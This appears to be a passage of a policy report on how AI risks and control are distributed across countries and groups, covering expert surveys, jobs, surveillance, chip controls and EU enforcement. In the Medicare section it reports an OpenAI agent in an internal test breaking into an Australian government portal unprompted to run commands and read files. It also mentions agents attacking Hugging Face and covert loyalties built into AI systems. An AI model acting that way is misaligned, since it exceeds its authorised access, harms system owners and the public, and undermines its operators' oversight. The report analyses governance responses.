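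A fixed financial threshold also makes disasters in poor countries less likely to count as catastrophes. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of yearly output in the United States. Somalia's entire output is only about $12 billion a year, so an attack that stopped its whole economy for a year wouldn't meet the threshold. The attack could still count as a catastrophe if enough people died, but more than one in twenty of Somalia's fewer than 20 million people would have to die.

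Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But the tournaments used much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, so the figures don't directly conflict. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the threshold and how much from the experts being more worried than the forecasters. Saeri and colleagues also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but the Metaculus question they cite is about a different event, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

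Experts also disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and an average can hide that disagreement. An average of 18% could mean that everyone said 18%, or that four-fifths of the experts said 5% and the rest said 70%.

The 18 probabilities can't be added together either. With each at 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same event. The survey had no question about this combined probability.

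The probabilities suggest that many specialists are seriously worried, but they are too imprecise to show which of the leading risks is greatest. The 95% confidence intervals for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) largely overlap. These intervals also reflect only variation among the experts, not the possibility that most of them are wrong.

### Who would suffer, and who should act?

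Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. The ranges below are the median ratings across most of the risks.

| Actor | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| Affected members of the public | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 | Comparatively low |

Governance bodies also received 4–5 for responsibility. The low ratings for users and infrastructure providers are less certain, because Saeri and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that both have moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

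The public was rated highly vulnerable partly because its category, "affected stakeholders", is defined as the people whom AI affects. The low rating for infrastructure providers is more informative. A company that rents out computing power can keep earning money while its customers' AI systems harm other people. Experts did consider these providers more vulnerable to a few risks, including cyberattacks, and one provider, Hugging Face, was broken into eight months after the survey ended.

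The case for holding developers responsible is that one model can contribute to many different harms. A developer that makes the model safer can reduce several risks at once, whereas a user or an employer can only act later and on a smaller scale. One expert disagreed, comparing AI to knives and arguing that if we blame manufacturers for stabbings, they will make only blunt knives, and criminals will use clubs. The comparison fits fairly well when the culprit is a fraudster whom the police can catch, but it fits an engineered epidemic badly because punishing the culprit afterwards would do little for the victims.

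Another expert argued that a company that sells automation shouldn't have to look after workers who lose their jobs, just as makers of solar panels don't have to look after coal miners. That seems more reasonable, since governments are better placed to provide unemployment benefits and retraining. But the government that has to pay for them may not be the one that can tax the AI company.

"Governance actor" is too broad a category to determine who should do what. It includes the governments of both Malawi and the United States. Both have an obligation to protect their people, but the US government has far more capability and causal influence because it can regulate several frontier developers directly. A single responsibility score doesn't show this difference because it combines obligation, capability and causal influence.

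Saeri and colleagues point out that a gap between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. Airline passengers suffer most in a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. The gap is tolerable in aviation because binding standards, inspections and lawsuits give airlines strong reasons to be careful. Comparable rules for AI are new or missing, and a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the full burden while everyone shares the benefit. MIT concludes that voluntary action isn't enough. The survey can't show which rules would work, since experts weren't asked to compare particular measures.

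### Which sectors are most vulnerable?

Experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Information includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. They gave health care a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and excessive reliance on AI.

Agriculture shares a category with mining, construction and manufacturing. The category received lower ratings of 2–3 because these industries use less AI. These ratings are a poor guide for low-income countries, where more than half of workers are farmers. A farmer who uses no AI can still lose a harvest because a distant war has made fertiliser unaffordable.

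### Whose judgement was it?

The experts came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. About 68% were men. One expert called the global south "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the north, but the survey could not test this because it sorted actors by type, not by country. It would give the people of countries A and B in the earlier cyberattack example the same rating, even though their risks are very different.

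The way Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel probably raised the estimates. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to accept. Others nominated themselves. The experts then rated their own specialities, which they may consider especially dangerous. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the 12% figure for that risk is based on very few people. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

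However, the survey ended before the more capable models and serious security incidents of 2026, so the same experts might give higher figures today.

The findings on vulnerability and responsibility are more reliable than the probability estimates because they don't depend on experts knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Experts also agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. But the panel included few people from the groups it described as most vulnerable, and those groups might have named different dangers or asked for different protections.

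### Young workers

Studies of jobs can show differences that a category such as "the public" hides. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, then followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

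Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). In July 2025, the same shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them, not to help them do it. AI may be better at replacing what graduates learn from textbooks than what experienced workers learn on the job.

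Total employment at ages 22–25 fell by only about 2%, because employment in less exposed jobs grew, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that AI destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs. The figure is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet establish how much of the 19% gap AI caused.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as a rival explanation. Jobs that people can do on a laptop at home are often ones AI can help with, so the two causes are hard to separate. Remote work could hurt beginners most because they need more supervision and learn partly by watching experienced colleagues (The Irish Times, 2026).

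Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. In an analysis that included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

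Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, reached a similar result for pay. He found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earned less than others, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, 2026).

The payroll study's results are different. The table shows how much employment of 22–25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the jobs.

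| Differences taken into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Education | −9.1 |
| Education, remote work and interest rates | −8.0 |

Allowing for remote work makes little difference here, even with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of it. Allowing for education makes a large difference, and the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could mean that demand for young graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces skills that graduates learn at university, allowing for education would also remove part of AI's real effect.

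The timing of the relative fall in junior hiring doesn't settle whether AI caused it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening into 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lasting drop in hiring takes several years to affect a whole age group. Nearly everyone aged 22–25 in 2022 has now left that group, so if the gap keeps growing over the next few years, an old, one-off shock will become a less convincing explanation.

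The two causes might also work together. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over. AI has probably contributed to young workers' difficulties, but no one has yet shown how much. The best test would compare similar companies that did and didn't adopt AI, though companies that adopt it may differ in other ways.

### Women and men

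Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's on average. The ILO found the same pattern worldwide in 2025, with 4.7% of women's jobs in its most exposed category, compared with 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries the figures were 9.6% and 3.5%, largely because women there do more of the clerical work. These figures don't measure how many women have lost work.

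Better robots could shift the greater risk from women to men, because men do most of the driving, construction and warehouse work in many places. Better robots could also reverse the order between rich and poor countries.

Women are also the main targets of sexual images made with AI. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok generated around New Year 2026. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 81% of those people appeared to be women. Someone can make such an image from an ordinary photograph, so a woman can be harmed without using AI.

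The Delphi study puts this abuse in the same category as fraud, scams and academic cheating, so a single rating for the category can't show that women suffer more from this abuse.

Men may face greater danger in war, because most soldiers are men and armies more readily treat men as combatants. Some of the Israeli officers who described the Lavender targeting system said they briefly checked each target, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

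### Speakers of less well-served languages

Developers have far more training data and safety tests in English than in most other languages. In 2025, government researchers from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and several other countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics like privacy and violent crime. The models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

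The researchers also found that the reliability of AI judges, which developers often use to check answers cheaply, varied by language. A developer relying on them could miss a problem that a native speaker would notice. The test covered only two models, and newer ones may be better protected. It also measured the models' answers, so it doesn't show how many people were harmed.

Models may also misrepresent what people in poorer countries think. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well language models could predict answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll. They described 2,420 groups in 59 countries by characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, and compared each model's predictions with the real answers. The models were more accurate for people in richer and more technologically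 advanced countries.

A government or aid agency that uses simulated opinions in place of a proper survey could easily misjudge what people want in the countries where it has the least other information.

Jian and colleagues found that asking in the local language usually helped, though this depended on the model. Extra training in a language also raised accuracy for its speakers, but unevenly. Average accuracy sometimes rose without becoming more equal across countries, because countries that were already well represented gained as much or more. A developer that reports only the average could therefore miss a widening gap between countries.

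### People under surveillance

AI lets a government search more faces, messages and travel records than its officials could check by hand. The people it watches usually can't refuse, and they may not know they are being watched. In the Delphi study, one expert cited the treatment of Uyghurs in China and of Palestinians as cases where discriminatory AI already does severe harm. This is one expert's opinion, not a measurement, and the study grouped surveillance with propaganda and censorship in a single category.

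In December 2025 the British government released tests of the software that police used to compare faces with a national database. When the person wasn't in the database, the software, at one setting, still suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so looking only at sex or only at ethnicity would have hidden the group most at risk.

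A false match doesn't automatically lead to an arrest, because an officer is supposed to check it. The government also said it had bought new software without significant bias. But more accurate software wouldn't protect people whom a government deliberately singles out, and could make them easier to find.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who was probably connected to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system. The case shows an intention to use AI for this kind of surveillance, but not how many people were affected.

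Britain published its error rates, but governments that use surveillance to suppress dissent have strong reasons to keep theirs secret. Researchers may therefore know least about the people in greatest danger.

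## Who controls advanced AI, and who is subject to that control?

A few companies in the United States and China decide how to build and run the most capable AI systems, and their governments can regulate or restrict them. People in most other countries are affected by these decisions but have little influence over the companies or the governments. The phrase "human control over AI" hides these differences, because a system can do what its owner wants and still harm people who had no say in it.

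### What control requires

Under the definition of control from Chin and colleagues, setting goals and reliably achieving them, a person, company or country must meet four requirements:

1. The person or group can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. They can notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on it, again and again.
3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
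4. The people and machines working for them pursue goals compatible with theirs.

One of the paper's examples is a delivery company whose driver steals the parcels. The driver fully controls the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries because the driver's goals no longer match the company's.

One group can also gain control at another's expense. For example, a government can use AI to restrain the voters who limit its power by threatening to remove it. But everyone can lose control at once, for instance if thousands of companies depend on the same AI service and it fails. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software.

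### Three levels of control

Chin and colleagues apply their definition to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. To see who bears risks that others create, it is more useful to ask about three relationships:

- Operators and their AI system: can the people running the system keep it within the limits they set?
- States and developers: can a government make a company change, delay or withdraw a system?
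- Affected foreign societies and both of the above: can people abroad find out what the company and its government are doing, and change it?

A society doesn't always need control over foreign AI, because the definition only requires that it can achieve its own goals, such as keeping its hospitals open. A country with good backups might manage that whatever a foreign company does. But backups don't protect against extinction, and the only way to reduce that risk is to influence the developers and governments that create it.

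A government can have firm control over a frontier AI developer while foreign institutions that use the developer's models have none. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos models, and the EU agency ENISA lost access and could do nothing about it.

| Situation | Operators over the system | State over the developer | Affected foreigners over both |
|---|---|---|---|
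| US order leads Anthropic to withdraw Mythos models, June 2026 | Intact | Strong | Weak |
| A government uses obedient AI to spy on a neighbour | Intact | Strong | None, unless the neighbour finds out |
| A criminal uses an open-weight model to rob a foreign bank | Intact, since the criminal is the operator | Largely lost once anyone can download the model | Depends on the bank's defences and foreign police |
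| OpenAI's agent breaks into an Australian government website, June 2026 | Failed | No known use of it | Weak at first, somewhat stronger later |

In three of these four situations, the operators have all the control they want over their AI systems, so research that made the systems more obedient would not have helped the people they were used on.

### Chips, data centres and developers

Very few companies and countries control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

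*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where the large cloud companies keep AI chips. "Compute North" countries host chips suitable for training advanced models. "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running models than to training them, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. *Position* uses the terms more loosely, to separate countries that have the chips from those that must rent them. Location matters because a government can inspect or shut down a data centre on its own territory, but not one abroad.

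Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in 32 countries, about one in six, in a 2025 count that the New York Times published in *The Global A.I. Divide*. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI. In the same year Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The exact shares are doubtful because the database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and data centres have multiplied since then. But the errors would have to be enormous for Africa or Latin America to have a large share.

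Hosting a data centre gives a country only partial control over it. Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Nairobi with Nvidia chips. Kenya can tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its electricity, but the company decides who may rent the chips, and the US government can block the sale of replacements.

Ownership of the developers is just as concentrated. *Position* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned, and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese. It puts France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates' G42 in a second tier. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain can regulate what it does there, but its parent company is in California.

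People elsewhere have helped build these systems without gaining influence over them. Chin and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's account of Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. OpenAI needed that work but could probably have hired people in many other countries to do it, so the workers had little bargaining power.

### Export controls

The United States also influences AI abroad by restricting chip sales. In October 2022, according to Gupta and Reddie, the US government restricted exports of chips that exceeded certain limits on processing power and data transfer speed because it wanted to slow China's military modernisation.

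In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls on advanced AI chips to most of the world. Eighteen trusted allies would have easy access; some 120 countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, would face quotas; and countries of concern would get almost nothing. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the scheme, saying it burdened American industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025, it let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. The countries with quotas could lobby against these decisions but had no vote on them.

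Gupta and Reddie argue that the rules were unstable because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Counting chips was much easier for officials than judging whether an AI system was dangerous, so limiting chips became the goal, and the debate then turned into a negotiation about industry and trade. Rules based on computing power also give the companies that own the most of it more influence, because regulators depend on them for information.

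The controls haven't stopped China from building strong models. Tencent and DeepSeek trained theirs on chips that the rules allowed. Still, DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Gupta and Reddie also object that chip controls make poorer countries dependent on rented American services. This is plausible for a country such as India, which could afford its own large data centres, but less convincing for the poorest countries. Ten thousand advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity, so most of these countries would have to rent even without a quota. Gupta and Reddie are more convincing when they point out that surveillance systems sold to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America don't need restricted chips. People in those regions may be more exposed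 to these systems than to anything the controls cover.

### Decisions inside the companies

Developers often decide for themselves whether to release a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cybersecurity models to approved users. OpenAI also paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

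These decisions are evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, and they probably protected people in many countries. But OpenAI chose the tests, judged the results and could change its mind. By November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company had fixed the problem or had become more willing to accept it.

### The Medicare case

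An incident in 2026 tested foreign control over an AI developer. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

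OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" and describes the agent's contacts with other websites as normal. Maurice Chiodo, one of Chin's co-authors, was more worried, calling the case a possible "significant escalation" compared with other recent incidents, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. They could both be right, because the agent exposed little of importance but, without being told to break in, got past a government's defences to answer a routine question.

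It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of past agent activity and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It later said it had spent the time before notifying Australia "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a week before the company notified Australia, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The reports don't establish whether Altman knew about the breach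 at the time.

OpenAI then sent its warning to an email address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the warning about 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

Control requires, among other things, noticing in time what is happening, and neither side did. OpenAI didn't notice what its agent had done, and the Australian government didn't notice the break-in. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed it. Australia's home affairs minister later said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw and now take about ten hours. If that is roughly right, checking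 an inbox once a day is too slow even when the warning arrives promptly.

The emails also show that the government had little control over how the breach was made public. On 18 September, staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. A Services Australia official planned to ask the company not to publish anything without the government's agreement. Australians learned of the breach on 24 September, after several days in which their government, like OpenAI, had been deciding when to tell them.

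#### What Australia could do about it

Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but it is unclear whether it covers an intrusion by an AI agent. HeadTopics reports that the agent in this case broke no current law, while Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reports that this is uncertain. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the police opened no investigation, saying nobody had formally reported a crime.

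A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, which it did not publish in full, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It plans to create a regulator that can fine AI companies. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent safety evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety rules and keep up with new standards. Officials are considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing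 harm.

None of this is law yet, though the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only call for officials to consider reporting rules and create no duty themselves. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI isn't expected to face any penalty for the June breach.

Australia did have some influence after the event. Albanese complained to Altman directly, and OpenAI apologised. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes that OpenAI also delayed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the disclosure. OpenAI's internal tests explain that delay better than Australian pressure does.

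Most countries would probably have had less influence than Australia, a rich American ally with a capable digital intelligence agency and its own AI Safety Institute. Even Australia depended on OpenAI to discover and report the breach. OpenAI found it only because it had started looking for misbehaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Similar breaches in countries with weaker monitoring may have gone unnoticed, and we can't tell how many.

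### The case for keeping control in few hands

If a few companies control the most capable AI, government inspectors could visit all of them, and one order could take a dangerous model off the market. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, governments can't inspect everyone who has it or withdraw it with an order.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Even if almost everyone behaved well, a few people would use such bombs to destroy cities. By the same argument, if AI makes some weapon that easy to build, safety will depend on limiting who can use that AI.

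The arithmetic is simple. If each of n independent users has a yearly chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With an invented q of 1%, the chance is about 3% for three users and 63% for a hundred.

The strongest reply is that wider access also helps defenders, so q may fall as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep AI from spreading would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society less resilient, so they would rather strengthen defences against misuse. This works fairly well for software, since companies looking for flaws can fix many of them before criminals exploit them. It works less well for engineered diseases, because people can't quickly become immune to them. The case for restricting a model therefore depends on what it can do, and a model that could help design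 a dangerous virus needs much tighter control than one that writes good legal letters.

### The case against

The main danger of concentrated control is that those who have it may use it to dominate everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). As in gradual disempowerment, AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The paper describes three ways in which this could help a small group:

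- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- A developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into systems that it sells to the army or the government.
- A few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons.

A seizure of power differs from other misuse because rivals can resist it. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of stopping an attempt, the attempt succeeds half the time against one rival but only about once in a thousand times against ten. Adding holders of advanced AI therefore lowers the chance of domination in this calculation, although it raises the chance of catastrophe in the calculation about misuse.

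Supporters of concentrated control can reply that a coup is easier to prevent at three companies than at a hundred. Auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, and the law could require military systems to refuse illegal orders. This argument is strong if the plotters are inside a company but weaker if they are in the government, because the auditors may answer to them. These safeguards also do little for foreigners. An AI system that obeyed American law would protect Americans from a coup, but the law might allow it to spy on Australians.

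Open-weight models protect less against domination than they seem to. If each running copy of a model needs one chip, a country with a thousand chips could run a thousand copies, and a company with a million chips could run a million. The company would have a thousand times as many AI workers, even though both have the same model. Spreading models without spreading compute could therefore greatly increase the danger of misuse while only slightly reducing the danger of domination.

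People in this dispute also often confuse the number of developers with the number of people who control them. Four competing American companies are all subject to one American government. Their rivalry might give Australia a choice of suppliers, but it wouldn't protect Australia from a decision by that government. A single international laboratory overseen by many governments would be one developer with many controllers. In principle it could limit both dangers, although governments that now have the lead would have to give it up, and a deadlocked board might leave the laboratory's staff in charge.

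People can reasonably disagree about whether advanced AI is more dangerous in the hands of a few or of many, partly because they live in different places. Someone who trusts her government but fears an engineered epidemic has good reason to prefer a few well-guarded developers, while a dissident would have good reason to fear that arrangement if his government were among the few in control.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

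Some people want to slow AI development while keeping the United States and its allies ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in AI, partly by limiting its rivals' access to chips.

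A country that is far ahead can afford to slow down for a while. How long depends on the size of the lead and on how fast each side moves. Let L be the lead in months, s the leader's speed and r the rival's speed, with 1 as the present speed of both. If the rival is faster, the lead lasts for:

L ÷ (r − s) months

For an invented lead of 12 months, this gives:

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts |
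|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 1 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 48 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Indefinitely |

If chip controls slowed the rival by a quarter, the leader could work at half speed for twice as long before the rival caught up. This is the best argument for combining restraint at home with restrictions abroad. The calculation leaves out spying and published research, which let a rival catch up faster, and nobody knows how large the American lead is.

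An agreement to slow down together would work better than chip controls, but the controls could make such an agreement harder to reach. China's government might see a slowdown on American terms as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, and could respond by spending more on its own chips and taking less care over safety. Supporters of the controls can answer that a government that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to end it. Both reactions are plausible, and the history of the controls since 2022 doesn't clearly show which is more likely.

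Even if the plan worked, its benefits would differ between countries. Everyone would gain time to prepare, including people in Kenya and Brazil. America's allies would also have some assurance that the leading power was friendly, though ENISA's experience suggests they couldn't count on access. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted the coalition to share AI's benefits with more countries in return for their support. That could be a good bargain for a poor country, but the country would receive those benefits on the coalition's terms and would have little protection if the coalition's leaders abused their power.

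## What can countries without frontier developers do to reduce their risk?

A government without a frontier developer can't order one to slow down. It can become less dependent on foreign suppliers, prepare for disasters, or join other governments in pressuring the developers. The table compares six options.

| Option | Main cost | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compute | Chips, electricity, engineers | Dependence on foreign cloud companies | Disasters that start abroad |
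| Open-weight models | Computers to run them; somewhat older abilities | Dependence on a single developer | Misuse by others who have the same model |
| Conditions on market access | Inspectors; possible loss of services or trade | Unsafe products on the home market | Models that companies run only abroad |
| Liability across borders | Long negotiations; insurance for developers | Harm without compensation | Harm too large for anyone to pay for |
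| Coalitions and treaties | Diplomacy and concessions | Potentially every risk, including extinction | Whatever non-members do |
| Domestic preparedness | Backups, food stores, trained staff | Damage from cyberattacks, epidemics and distant wars | Extinction; loss of income and influence |

Only an agreement that binds the leading developers could do much about extinction, and no outsider can bring one about alone.

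### National compute

A publicly funded data centre gives local researchers and companies computing power that a foreign cloud provider can't switch off. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill and Dhar call India's commitment to offer 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates a meaningful step. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost about $1.1 billion, which is roughly 0.03% of India's annual output but almost a tenth of Somalia's. The Center for Global Development warns that governments often measure the full cost of such programmes poorly.

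Countries without frontier developers could share computing power. Gill and Dhar illustrate the need by imagining two engineers working on the same harvest forecast for West Africa. The one in London can test a change every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days. Sharing would require rules on who may use the chips, when, and with whose data. Without them, chips in Hyderabad would do little for a researcher in Accra. Gill and Dhar's model is the computing grid of 170 centres in 42 countries that serves CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

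A shared computing grid would spread the cost among countries that can't afford their own. It may be harder to arrange for AI than for physics, because AI chips have commercial and military value. In a crisis, the country hosting the chips might keep them for itself.

National compute gives a country a few years of independence, provided it has a good model to run. After that, the country needs replacement chips, and the United States can block their sale. More chips also wouldn't have kept Claude Mythos available to the EU agency ENISA in June 2026, because Anthropic owns the model, so ENISA could only have used them to run a different one.

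### Open-weight models

Countries without frontier developers can use open-weight models to depend less on foreign companies. Once a government has downloaded one, the developer can't take it back, raise its price or see what officials ask it. According to The Irish Times, Chinese developers publish their models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep models such as ChatGPT and Claude on their own servers. In September 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, offered to help set up an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

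Countries that rely on open-weight models get new capabilities after a delay. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate was about a year. Both estimates predate the restricted cybersecurity models of 2026, for which the delay could be longer.

Even a short delay between the release of a restricted model and an equally capable downloadable one matters in cybersecurity. If the delay is three months, organisations with access to the restricted model have about that long to repair their software before criminals can download an equivalent. A country outside the access programmes gets a model that capable on the same day as the criminals.

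A government can rely on open-weight models without wanting every model to be open. The danger comes from a model's release, so one more user of a model that is already public adds almost no risk. A poor country could sensibly run today's open-weight models in its clinics and still oppose the release of one that could help someone make a biological weapon. European law makes a similar distinction. According to Arab48, an open licence doesn't exempt a model's developer from safety duties if the model could cause large-scale harm.

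Countries that use downloaded models still partly depend on the developers, who may stop publishing new ones. Few governments could check a downloaded model for hidden behaviour that favours its developer.

### Conditions on market access

A government can also set safety conditions for foreign companies that sell AI in its country. The European Union has gone furthest, with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties to deal with large-scale dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Arab48, these duties include testing models for weaknesses, reducing the risks, protecting the models from attack and reporting serious incidents.

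The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does so through its AI Office, which has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in three steps:

1. The office can demand documents and information about a model.
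2. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to the source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem. In an extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also negotiate first and make the company's promises legally binding.

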